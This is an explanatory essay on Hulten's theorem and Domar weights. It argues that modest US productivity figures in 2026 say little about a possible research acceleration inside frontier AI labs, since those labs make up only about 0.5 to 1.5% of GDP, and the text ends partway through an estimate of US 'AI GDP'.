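# Hulten's theorem and why productivity statistics can miss an acceleration inside AI labs

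## The question and the terms it uses

Hulten's theorem is a result in growth accounting, the branch of economics that traces a country's growth to its sources. The economist Charles Hulten published it in 1978. Under the theorem, a productivity gain in one sector raises the productivity of the whole economy by roughly the gain multiplied by that sector's sales as a share of GDP. The theorem is relevant to artificial intelligence because the companies that build the most capable AI models are still a small part of the economy, and many people judge how fast AI is progressing by national statistics.

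Two figures from November 2026 seem hard to reconcile. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. The same month, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed measurements that OpenAI had just published. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, they calculated that the company's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Can both figures be true, and if so, how much can we learn about the second from the first?

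### The two figures

A rise of 2.1% is ordinary. US labour productivity grew about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it grew roughly 3% a year. The 2.1% is also a first estimate. On December 8 the bureau put third-quarter growth at 4.9%, as reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026), but that is an annualised rate, which scales up the change from the previous quarter as if it continued for a year. The rise within the quarter was about 1.2%. Quarterly growth varies a good deal, which is a reason to prefer the year-on-year figure.

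Even the pickup since 2022 may owe little to AI. CSIS gives more weight to firms shedding workers they had kept through 2020 and 2021 than to AI. Four economists at the Federal Reserve Board likewise think the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. To compute the pretraining loss, researchers take fresh text, note the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of this quantity in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, under the name log-perplexity. According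 to a summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), it fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and then to below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with about 2.2 for the newer models.

OpenAI's record covers 13 models, all scored on the same held-out sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the models' losses. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

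The factor of seven probably exaggerates the change in the overall pace of AI research, because the loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages. The flat part of the curve therefore hides a lot of progress. Two broader indices of model capabilities, ECI and MCI, show no such break. METR's tentative explanation of the mismatch, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till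 glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models may differ in how well they use long outputs.

The break may also have a more mundane explanation. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of unused computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but the held-out sample is small.

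These objections weaken the number but don't refute it. By one measure, OpenAI started producing results much faster in 2026. Its *research productivity*, meaning research results per unit of labour and compute, may not have risen as much, because OpenAI may have used more of both. What follows assumes only that a large acceleration inside the labs is a real possibility.

### Output, prices and productivity

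Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Say a miller grows his own grain and sells flour for $40 to a baker, who sells the bread for $100. These sales add $100 to GDP, because the price of the bread already includes the flour. *Value added* is a producer's sales minus the inputs it bought from others. The miller's value added is $40 and the baker's is $60, which together equal the $100 counted in GDP. A law firm's subscription to an AI model is an intermediate input, like the baker's flour. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) explains that most AI production drops out of final GDP in this way.

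*Nominal* output is output in current dollars. *Real* output is output with price changes removed, and the *deflator* is the price index economists use to remove them. If the baker's sales rise from $100 to $110 while the price of a loaf rises by 10%, nominal output and the deflator both rise by 10%, and real output is unchanged.

The deflator matters little for bread, but for AI it can decide the answer. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that US spending on AI compute grew 142% in 2025, to about $219 billion, while quality-adjusted AI output grew 2,271%. The gap comes from their price indices. The steepest, for running trained models, falls 94% a year, whereas in official statistics a quality-adjusted decline of 20 to 30% a year is already an outlier. They adjust for quality using benchmark scores, and concede that nobody knows how well those scores track economic value.

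*Labour productivity* is real output per hour worked. If a baker who needed ten hours to make 100 loaves now needs eight, the baker's productivity has risen from 10 loaves an hour to 12.5. The 2.1% figure is a change in this ratio for all US businesses outside farming.

*Total factor productivity*, or TFP, is the output growth that the growth of labour and capital does not explain. If the baker got to 12.5 loaves an hour by buying a second oven, economists attribute at least part of the gain to capital. If she got there by rearranging the kitchen, with the same oven and the same staff, it is TFP. The usual decomposition is

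$$g_{\text{output per hour}} = \alpha\, g_{\text{capital per hour}} + (1-\alpha)\, g_{\text{labour quality}} + g_{\text{TFP}}$$

where each $g$ is a growth rate and $\alpha$ is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. With $\alpha = 0.4$, capital per hour up 3%, labour quality unchanged and output per hour up 2%, capital explains 1.2 points and TFP growth is the remaining 0.8.

*The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025) applies this decomposition to US data, comparing 2010–2019 with 2023 to mid-2025. The contribution of capital per hour rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year and that of labour quality from 0.2 to 0.4, while TFP growth improved only modestly. Hulten's theorem is about TFP, but the headline figure is labour productivity, which also rises when companies install more equipment.

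The last term is *log points*. A change in log points is 100 times the change in the natural logarithm, so a doubling is 69 log points and a tenfold rise is 230. Small changes are nearly the same in log points as in per cent (2.1% is 2.1 log points). Large changes are easier to handle in log points because they can be added. Two doublings in a row make 139 log points, while two successive rises of 100% make a total rise of 300%.

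### Gains inside the labs, and money spent on them

A *frontier lab* is a company, or a division of one, that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An acceleration is *confined to labs* when AI research has sped up but the rest of the economy produces as it did before. For example, a lab's models might design and run most of its experiments, so that the lab does in one month what used to take six, while hospitals, law firms and factories keep using the same AI products in the same way.

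Some of the benefit always spreads beyond the labs, so confinement is a matter of degree. Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than in the economy as a whole since generative AI arrived, according to FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, so it is reasonable to start with the case of complete confinement.

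AI can raise GDP in two ways, which people often confuse. The first is spending. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts as investment and adds to GDP straight away, whether or not the models that run there turn out to be any good. (Imported chips are an exception, since GDP excludes imports.) The second is productivity, which can rise with hardly any spending, as when an accountant uses an AI model to close the books in three days instead of five.

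Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, has made a claim about each. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported his view that data on employment, productivity and inflation still showed no sign of AI. By November he was estimating that AI-related investment had contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The two claims are consistent because the first concerns what people get out of AI and the second concerns what companies spend to build it. Strong GDP growth during a data-centre boom is therefore poor evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

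### The share rule

Suppose a sector with sales equal to 1% of GDP doubles its productivity, making twice as much from the same inputs. A doubling is 69 log points, and 1% of 69 is 0.69, so the productivity of the whole economy rises by about 0.7%.

The rule's 0.7% is plausible because it lies between the results of two simple cases. If buyers want no more of the sector's product than before, the sector can make the same amount with half its inputs, freeing the other half, worth about 0.5% of GDP, for use elsewhere. If it instead keeps all its inputs and sells twice as much at the old price, GDP rises by 1%. The gain comes only once. If the doubling takes a year, growth is 0.7 percentage points higher that year and then drops back, unless the sector keeps improving.

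The proof of Hulten's theorem requires some conditions on markets, and strictly it covers only small gains. Economists still use the theorem to forecast AI's effects. Daron Acemoglu used it for one of the best-known forecasts, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different inputs and reached a very different conclusion, as the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes.

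### The inference under test

The share rule puts in doubt the argument that, because productivity figures are modest, nothing dramatic is happening inside the AI labs. That argument assumes that a dramatic change inside the labs would appear in the figures.

It goes back to a remark the economist Robert Solow made in 1987: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Slok repeated it about AI in his February note, though he allowed that the effects might just be slow to arrive. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) is a closer match. It responds to "Something Big Is Happening", a viral essay by the startup founder Matt Shumer, that the economy has so far "not played along". The Gulf Times opinion piece *Measuring AI’s economic impact* finds no convincing evidence that AI is transforming the global economy and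 adds that, without reliable data, a real transformation is hard to tell from a speculative bubble.

None of these writers states the final inference explicitly. The Social Europe article even blames a bottleneck and says outright that the technology is not weak. The inference is mostly implied, but readers can easily draw it.

Specialists who have thought about the labs, including the sceptics, tend to avoid this inference. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, but he argues from software engineering rather than GDP: at many companies AI came to write nearly all the code, and the pace of releases rose only moderately. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They also expect economic growth of perhaps 4 to 5% a year over the next 10 to 15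 years, with anything above 10% extremely unlikely. The inference treats these two beliefs as incompatible.

Modest figures are evidence about the labs only if the first premise holds. A dramatic acceleration would show in a number like 2.1% only if the labs made up a large enough share of GDP for their own gains to move it, or if those gains had already reached other producers.

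## Hulten's theorem and the conditions under which it holds

The share rule began as the answer to a bookkeeping problem. In 1957 Robert Solow found a way to measure TFP growth. He treated the economy as one large firm with the production function

$$Q = A\,F(K, L)$$

where $Q$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the efficiency with which the economy uses them. Nobody can observe $A$ directly. But if employers pay workers and the owners of capital what they add to output, then labour's share of income is also the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%, and the same goes for capital. Income shares can therefore serve as the weights in the usual decomposition, and the TFP growth that it leaves over, also called the Solow residual, is the growth of $A$.

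Hulten (2009), in *Growth Accounting*, stresses that the calculation uses only prices and quantities, so economists don't have to know the shape of $F$. But the residual then also picks up whatever statisticians leave out or measure badly. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it "a measure of our ignorance".

Firms in an economy buy from each other, so when a steelmaker improves, cars get cheaper too. Domar (1961), in *On the measurement of technological change*, proposed a way to add up the gains. Suppose one industry makes an intermediate good and another uses it to make a final good. Domar substituted the first industry's production function into the second's. The economy's residual then equals the final-good industry's own gain, plus the supplier's gain times the percentage by which final output rises when the supply of the intermediate good rises by 1%. For an economy with many industries,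 he proposed multiplying each industry's gain by the ratio of its total sales to the value of all final output, then adding the results. Economists now call this ratio the *Domar weight*.

Domar's argument had gaps. Gollop (1979), in *Accounting for Intermediate Input*, objects that it relied on one particular formula for combining inputs (Cobb–Douglas, in which each input's share of costs never changes) and ignored whatever an industry supplies to itself. Hulten (1978), in *Growth Accounting with Intermediate Inputs*, showed that the weights are right much more generally. He defined aggregate productivity growth as the speed at which the production possibility frontier moves outward. The frontier is the set of the largest combinations of final goods that an economy can make from given amounts of labour and capital. He then wrote each industry's output growth as its own residual plus the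 growth of its inputs, and added up. Sales between industries cancel, because one firm's sale is another firm's purchase, and the result is

$$g_{\text{TFP}} = \sum_i D_i\, g_{A_i}, \qquad D_i = \frac{\text{sales of producer } i}{\text{GDP}}$$

where $g_{A_i}$ is the productivity growth of producer $i$ and $D_i$ is its Domar weight.

### The proof by the envelope theorem

A later, shorter proof makes it clearer why such a simple rule could be true. Baqaee and Farhi (2019) use it for a very general economy in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. Mukoyama (2021), in *Hulten's Theorem*, writes it out for a simpler economy in which labour is the only input that firms don't produce.

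There are $N$ goods. Producer $i$ uses $\ell_i$ workers and an amount $x_{ij}$ of each good $j$, and makes

$$y_i = A_i F_i(\ell_i, x_{i1}, \dots, x_{iN}).$$

Other firms buy some of this output, and households buy the rest, $c_i$. Real GDP is $Y = U(c_1, \dots, c_N)$, where $U$ measures how much households value what they buy, scaled so that doubling every purchase doubles $Y$. The total supply of labour is $\bar\ell$.

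First, replace the market with an imaginary planner. If every market is competitive, the economy ends up where a planner would put it if she wanted to make $Y$ as large as possible. (Economists call this the first welfare theorem.) The planner can't use more of any good than the economy makes, or more labour than it has. Her problem is to maximise

$$\mathcal{L} = U(c_1,\dots,c_N) + \sum_i \mu_i\Big[A_iF_i(\ell_i, x_{i1},\dots,x_{iN}) - c_i - \sum_j x_{ji}\Big] + \nu\Big[\bar\ell - \sum_i \ell_i\Big].$$

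The number $\mu_i$ is the amount by which $Y$ would rise if one more unit of good $i$ dropped from the sky.

The second step is to show that $\mu_i$ is the price of good $i$. At the planner's best choice, one more unit of good $i$ is worth the same to a household as to the economy, so $\partial U/\partial c_i = \mu_i$. Households in a market keep buying a good until the last unit is worth its price, so $\partial U/\partial c_i = p_i$ as well, and therefore $\mu_i = p_i$.

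Third, raise $A_i$ by a tiny amount. Everything in the economy may now shift: workers change jobs, firms change suppliers and households change what they buy. But the planner had already chosen all of these to make $Y$ as large as possible, so a tiny change in any of them has no first-order effect on $Y$. This is the *envelope theorem*. Only the direct effect of $A_i$ is left:

$$\frac{dY}{dA_i} = \mu_i F_i = \frac{p_i y_i}{A_i}.$$

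Finally, turn this into percentages by multiplying both sides by $A_i$ and dividing by $Y$, which equals $\sum_j p_j c_j$:

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{d\ln A_i} = \frac{p_i y_i}{\sum_j p_j c_j} = D_i.$$

Since the amount of labour is fixed, any growth in $Y$ is growth in TFP. If several producers improve at once, their contributions add up, which gives Hulten's formula.

The third step, which people tend to distrust, relies on the fact that an economy gains very little by moving workers into the industry that has just improved. Suppose an AI company employs 100 people, and the last worker hired adds $50 an hour, the same as in a bakery. (If workers added more in one place, employers there would already have outbid the others for them.) Now the AI company's productivity rises by 1%. At the old price, its existing staff together produce $50 an hour more. A baker who moves to the AI company adds at most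 $50.50 an hour instead of $50, a gain of 50 cents. If two bakers move, the economy gains at most $1 an hour on top of the $50.

If productivity rises by 10% and 20 bakers move, each adds at most $5 an hour more than before, so the move is worth up to $100 an hour, compared with a direct gain of $500. The direct gain has grown tenfold, while the gain from moving people has grown a hundredfold. Reallocation is therefore negligible only when the productivity change is small enough.

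David Baqaee points out in EconomicDynamics (2021) that competitive pricing matters to this argument in two ways. It means that reallocating resources yields no first-order gain, and it makes a firm's spending on an input a measure of how much that input contributes to its output. For a small change, an economist therefore needs to know only sales, and not who supplies whom, how easily buyers can find substitutes or how quickly workers can change jobs.

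The theorem gives the gain to the whole economy but does not determine which industries expand. Hulten compares this to a sales tax, which a firm pays but may pass on to its customers. Likewise, a gain that starts in chip making may show up mostly as extra output of something else. How the gain spreads depends on many elasticities that are hard to measure, but the total, weighted by what each industry sells to final buyers, is simple.

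### Why the weight is sales

Hulten's theorem weights a company by its sales, which include the value of goods that other companies made. This may seem odd, because GDP leaves out intermediate sales to avoid such double counting.

When a producer's $A_i$ rises by 1%, it gets 1% more output from the same inputs, including those it buys from suppliers. Each extra unit is worth its price to the buyer, whether that is a household or another firm, so the gain is 1% of the producer's total sales. Value added would be too small a base, because it covers only the contribution of the producer's own workers and equipment.

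For the same reason, the weights can add up to more than one, unlike value-added shares, which always add up to exactly one. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that in the third quarter of 2024, US producers had sales of $50.9 trillion at an annual rate, while GDP was $29.3 trillion, so the Domar weights of the whole economy added up to about 1.7. If every US producer became 1% more productive, aggregate productivity would rise by about 1.7%, because each firm would benefit from its own improvement and from more plentiful supplies.

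There is a second correct method, which uses value added throughout. Instead of asking how much more a firm makes from all its inputs, it asks how much more value the firm adds per unit of its own labour and capital. Gollop proves that the two methods give the same total. If purchased inputs make up a fraction $m$ of a firm's costs, then

$$\text{value-added productivity growth} = \frac{\text{productivity growth from all inputs}}{1-m}.$$

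The value-added figure is larger, the value-added weight is smaller, and the two differences cancel.

### A chip maker and an AI company

Suppose an economy has a GDP of $1,000 billion. A chip maker sells $40 billion of chips a year, all of them to an AI company, and buys nothing from other firms. The chips wear out within the year, so statisticians don't count them as investment, as they would if the chips lasted for years. The AI company sells $100 billion of AI services a year to households. Both companies become 1% more productive, meaning they make 1% more from the same inputs.

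| | Chip maker | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $40 billion | $100 billion |
| Purchased inputs | $0 | $40 billion |
| Value added | $40 billion | $60 billion |
| Domar weight | 4% | 10% |
| Value-added share | 4% | 6% |
| Productivity gain, all inputs | 1% | 1% |
| Productivity gain, value added | 1% | 1.67% |

With sales as the weights, the chip maker contributes 4% of 1%, or 0.04%, and the AI company contributes 10% of 1%, or 0.10%. The total is 0.14%.

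Measured by value added, the chip maker again contributes 0.04%. The AI company makes $1 billion more from the same inputs, which is 1.67% of its $60 billion of value added. Taking 6% of that 1.67% gives 0.10%, so the total is again 0.14%.

We can check this by following the goods from the chip maker to households. The chip maker makes 1% more chips. Chips are 40% of the AI company's costs, so 1% more of them lets it make 0.4% more AI services. Its own improvement adds another 1%. Households get 1.4% more AI services, worth $1.4 billion, which is 0.14% of GDP.

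The methods agree only if one uses the same definition throughout. Multiplying the AI company's 1% by its value-added share of 6% brings the total to 0.10%, which is too low, while multiplying 1.67% by the Domar weight of 10% brings it to about 0.21%, which is too high. This mistake is easy to make with AI companies because they buy so much from others. A claim that an AI company has doubled its productivity is of little use until one knows whether the inputs include the computing power it buys.

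Domar weights also depend on company boundaries. If the chip maker and the AI company merge, the sale of chips becomes an internal transfer and disappears from the figures. The merged company has sales of $100 billion and a Domar weight of 10%, down from a combined 14%. But its productivity gain is 1.4%, because it gets 1.4% more services from the same labour and capital, so the contribution is still 0.14%. Hulten counts this sensitivity to mergers as a drawback of using sales, along with the poor data on sales between firms. Many economists use value added for these reasons.

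Hulten still prefers the sales-based measure on theoretical grounds. Value-added productivity describes a firm's technology exactly only if the firm's technical progress never makes purchased inputs more effective. Gollop gives the example of a supermarket manager who can have an employee stack the ice cream or pay the supplier to have its delivery driver do it. The employee's work counts as labour and the driver's as a purchased input, but the work is the same, so a model that lets progress affect only the employee's work makes little sense. It would make even less sense for an AI company that learns to answer the same number of queries with fewer rented chips, which are a purchased input.

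### The conditions

The proof relies on five conditions.

- Prices are competitive, so each good sells for what it costs to make one more unit. This excludes companies with enough market power to charge more.
- Returns to scale are constant, so a firm that doubles all its inputs doubles its output. This excludes a company that pays a large fixed sum to train a model and can then serve each extra customer cheaply.
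- The change in productivity is small. This excludes doublings and tenfold gains, which can change the weights themselves.
- The supplies of labour and capital are fixed. This excludes people who work longer because wages have risen, and data centres that companies build because the gain has made them profitable.
- Technology comes from outside the model. This excludes research that companies pay for, and discoveries that spread from one company to another.

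Some of these conditions are less strict than they look. Baqaee and Farhi show that constant returns can also cover firms that get less and less from each extra unit of input, if we treat the firm's profit as payment for another input it owns in fixed supply, such as a good location. Baqaee adds that the theorem holds even with fixed costs if the market outcome is efficient, though in general there is no reason to expect it to be. He also notes that only the GDP result requires a fixed supply of labour. If people work more when wages rise, GDP rises by more than the Domar weight implies, but the formula for TFP still holds.

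The first condition is also slightly stronger than necessary. The proof above assumes that every choice in the economy is the best possible, including what households consume. *How Do Sectoral Shocks Shape Future GDP?* (Ho, Lashkari and Sarte, 2026) replaces this with the weaker assumption that production is efficient. If firms don't waste inputs and returns are constant, the Domar weight still gives the immediate effect on GDP, even when households save too little or buy the wrong things.

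Efficient production is still a strong assumption. If it held exactly, moving resources between firms would never raise aggregate productivity on its own, because the last dollar spent on inputs would yield the same everywhere. But Hulten reports that studies of individual firms and plants find that a measurable part of productivity growth comes from resources moving between them. He lists several possible reasons, including monopoly pricing, taxes, regulation and the time new techniques take to spread.

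The last condition is the most awkward for frontier labs, because producing new technology is their main business. The theorem can still be applied to a lab if $A_i$ is understood as the lab's *AI service productivity*, the quantity of constant-quality AI services it delivers per unit of input, rather than its research productivity. If a lab's researchers suddenly make discoveries six times as fast, $A_i$ stays the same until the lab uses those discoveries in something it sells. Hulten's formula can be used to calculate what a rise in $A_i$ is worth to the economy, but it takes the rise itself as given.

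Treating technology as free also affects what TFP measures. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, recalls Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches's 1967 point that the workers and equipment companies use for research are already counted in labour and capital. TFP therefore includes only the part of innovation that nobody paid for. If society gained no more from research than the companies that funded it did, the whole effect of research would count as a return on those inputs, and none of it would appear in TFP.

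### The capital that a productivity gain brings with it

On the first page of his 1978 paper, Hulten calls the residual, the usual measure of productivity's contribution to growth, "rather misleading". When an economy becomes more productive, it produces more and invests part of the extra output in machines and buildings. Standard growth accounting credits the growth that follows to capital, even though that capital wouldn't exist without the productivity gain.

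He gives an example in the 2001 survey. Suppose technical progress has long raised output per worker by a steady 6% a year, and a third of income goes to the owners of capital. Capital per worker also grows by 6% a year, since investment keeps pace with output. A growth accountant would attribute a third of the growth, 2 percentage points, to capital and the remaining 4 points to TFP. Yet all 6 points come from technical progress, because capital per worker would eventually stop growing if that progress stopped.

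Hulten had estimated the size of this effect for the United States in 1975. From 1948 to 1966, output grew by 4.15% a year and the residual by 1.42% a year, so productivity seemed to explain 34% of growth. When he included the capital that the productivity gains had induced, productivity's contribution rose to 2.67% a year, or nearly 64% of growth. He and T. N. Srinivasan later made a similar correction for Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan from 1966 to about 1990, which raised productivity's share from about a third to nearly half. Hulten acknowledges that the exact size of the correction is uncertain, because it depends on how easily capital can replace labour and on which of the two the new technology favours.

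This means the later effect is larger. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds capital fixed and describes the immediate effect. Ho and colleagues trace the timing of a productivity gain that lasts for one period. GDP rises at once by the Domar weight times the gain. In later periods, productivity returns to its earlier level, and GDP is higher only because the economy has more capital.

The effect of a productivity gain over several years depends on what the sector makes. Each sector's Domar weight can be split into the part of the gain that people consume immediately and the part that goes into investment and reaches them later. Investment accounts for 93% of the weight in construction, while immediate consumption accounts for 90% in food and accommodation. Two sectors with the same weight can therefore have the same effect this year but quite different effects over the next three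 years. AI chipmaking is presumably closer to construction, since most customers buy the chips to equip data centres.

Baqaee and Malmberg (2025), in *Long-Run Comparative Statics*, suggest treating capital as another intermediate input when analyzing lasting productivity gains. Over a long enough period, the economy makes and uses up machines, just as it does the chips in the example above. A sector's long-run weight then includes its contribution to other sectors through the equipment they buy, as well as through their everyday supplies.

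Induced capital also widens the gap between TFP and the headline figure, output per hour. When a sector with sales of 1% of GDP doubles its productivity, the share rule gives a 0.7% rise in TFP alone. If capital eventually grew in line with output, and its share of income were a third, output per hour would rise by about 1.0%. The ratio that Hulten found for 1948 to 1966 would imply a rise of about 1.3%. Companies need years to build that much capital, so the first year's data would show a rise much closer to 0.7%.

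## How much of the economy the frontier labs account for

The examples so far have used a sector with sales of 1% of GDP. The frontier labs are close to that size in late 2026 if we count the research they do for themselves as well as the services they sell. The total could easily be about 0.5% or 1.5% of GDP, because three of the five leading labs publish no usable figures of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales, excluding internal research, are about 0.4% of GDP.

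### Services and research

A lab has two outputs, AI services and research. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), labs earn most of their revenue from subscriptions to applications such as chatbots and from per-token charges to companies that connect their own software to a model. The research consists of training runs, experiments and new algorithms that will end up in later models.

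A lab mostly keeps its research, so there are no sales to put in a Domar weight. But a firm that builds its own warehouse has still produced a warehouse, and statisticians count the building as investment. As Korinek and McKelvey note, the international guidelines for national accounts have treated research in the same way since their 2008 revision. With no sale price to go by, statisticians value a lab's own research at what it cost, which is mainly computing power and salaries. A lab's weight is therefore

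$$D_{\text{lab}} = \frac{\text{services sold}}{\text{GDP}} + \frac{\text{cost of own research}}{\text{GDP}}.$$

Counting both last year's research and the services it helps produce this year isn't double counting. GDP also includes both a new oven and the bread later baked in it.

The two fractions need to stay separate because research productivity can rise well before AI service productivity does. When a lab's research speeds up, only the second fraction applies until the lab uses the results in the services it sells.

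### OpenAI

Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter, which is equivalent to $40 billion a year.

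The cost of OpenAI's research is harder to estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's spending, reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, but some of that compute serves customers. Anthropic's spending is the best guide to the split. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion for customers, so research took 60% of the total. The same share of OpenAI's commitment would be about $30 billion.

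The estimate should also include researchers' salaries. Anthropic's remaining costs in 2025 were $2.9 billion. If half of that went on research, it added about a third to the cost of the research compute. Adding a third to OpenAI's $30 billion gives $40 billion.

The Next Web's figures allow a rough check. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so its adjusted costs were about $21 billion, or $84 billion at an annual rate. Research would be just under half of that, which seems plausible.

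US GDP was $29.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2024. If it has grown by about 4.5% a year in current dollars since then, it is now about $32 trillion. (Being wrong by a trillion would change the weights by only about 3%, so this is the least of the worries.) OpenAI's weight is then

$$\frac{50}{32{,}000} + \frac{40}{32{,}000} \approx 0.16\% + 0.12\% \approx 0.28\%.$$

### The other labs

Anthropic's figures are much better, because the company filed to go public in October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second and $1.38 billion a year earlier, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The third-quarter revenue is equivalent to $68 billion a year. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates in *Anthropic* that the annual rate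 had reached $80 billion by the end of October.

Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half went to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*), so the 60% research share used for OpenAI may be slightly low for Anthropic. Under the same rule as for OpenAI, Anthropic's research costs about $32 billion a year and its total weight is 0.35%. Anthropic also says in its IPO filing that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

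The numbers for the other three labs are mostly guesswork. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that Google and Meta don't disclose the revenues and profits of their AI research units. SpaceXAI is part of SpaceX, which recently reported its first profit as a public company. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, attributes the profit to the AI business, but that business doesn't only sell AI models. Anthropic has agreed to buy compute from SpaceXAI, according to Williams (2026) in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

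A lab's compute indicates, at least roughly, how much research it does. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI may have been narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, though DeepMind could have had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, a standard Nvidia chip. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, SpaceXAI was probably fifth, and Meta's position is uncertain. So it is reasonable to suppose that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together do about as much research as OpenAI and Anthropic together.

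The table uses three sets of assumptions.

- The low case leaves out Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. It takes third-quarter sales at an annual rate, treats half of the compute bill as research (the split that Korinek and McKelvey assume for the whole industry) and ignores salaries.
- The middle case uses the latest annualised sales, $50 billion for OpenAI and $80 billion for Anthropic, and the research estimates above. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI match the other two in research and sell $40 billion of AI services. The $40 billion is a guess, and it is fairly low because much of their AI reaches people inside products such as search, which earn money from advertising.
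- The high case puts OpenAI's sales at $70 billion, a figure that includes its partners' share of sales. Two-thirds of compute goes to research and salaries add half as much again, so research costs as much as the whole compute bill. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI match the other two in both sales and research.

| $ billion a year, late 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: OpenAI and Anthropic | 108 | 130 | 150 |
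| Sales: Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | 0 | 40 | 150 |
| Own research: OpenAI and Anthropic | 45 | 72 | 90 |
| Own research: Google, Meta and SpaceXAI | 0 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 153 | 314 | 480 |
| Weight of services | 0.34% | 0.53% | 0.94% |
| Weight of research | 0.14% | 0.45% | 0.56% |
| Total weight | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Most of the spread comes from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. For OpenAI and Anthropic alone, the range is only 0.5% to 0.75%. The estimate in the research row should become more reliable if labs publish how they allocate their compute, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes.

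These weights are for late 2026 and would have been far too high a year earlier. In *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) calculate that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion in August. The 2.1% rise in output per hour covers the year to the third quarter of 2026, and economists usually average the weights at the start and end of a growth period. Anthropic's annualised sales were $5.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $68 billion a year later, which gives an average of $37 billion, less than half of what the middle case uses. For the past year's productivity growth, the share rule therefore calls for a weight well below 1%.

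### A broader measure

Korinek and McKelvey estimate US "AI GDP" starting from the electricity that AI data centres use, with almost no use of company accounts. In current dollars, their estimates are $42 billion for 2023, $102 billion for 2024 and $251 billion for 2025, or about 0.8% of GDP in 2025.

They imagine that all the country's AI data centres and AI research are on an island. The island's GDP is its sales to the mainland plus its investment in new models, minus the inputs it buys from the mainland. The calculation for 2025 goes as follows.

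1. From projected electricity use and the power consumption of each type of chip, they work out how many hours the chips ran. They multiply these hours by rental prices, using the lowest contract rate available for each chip, and get $219 billion of compute.
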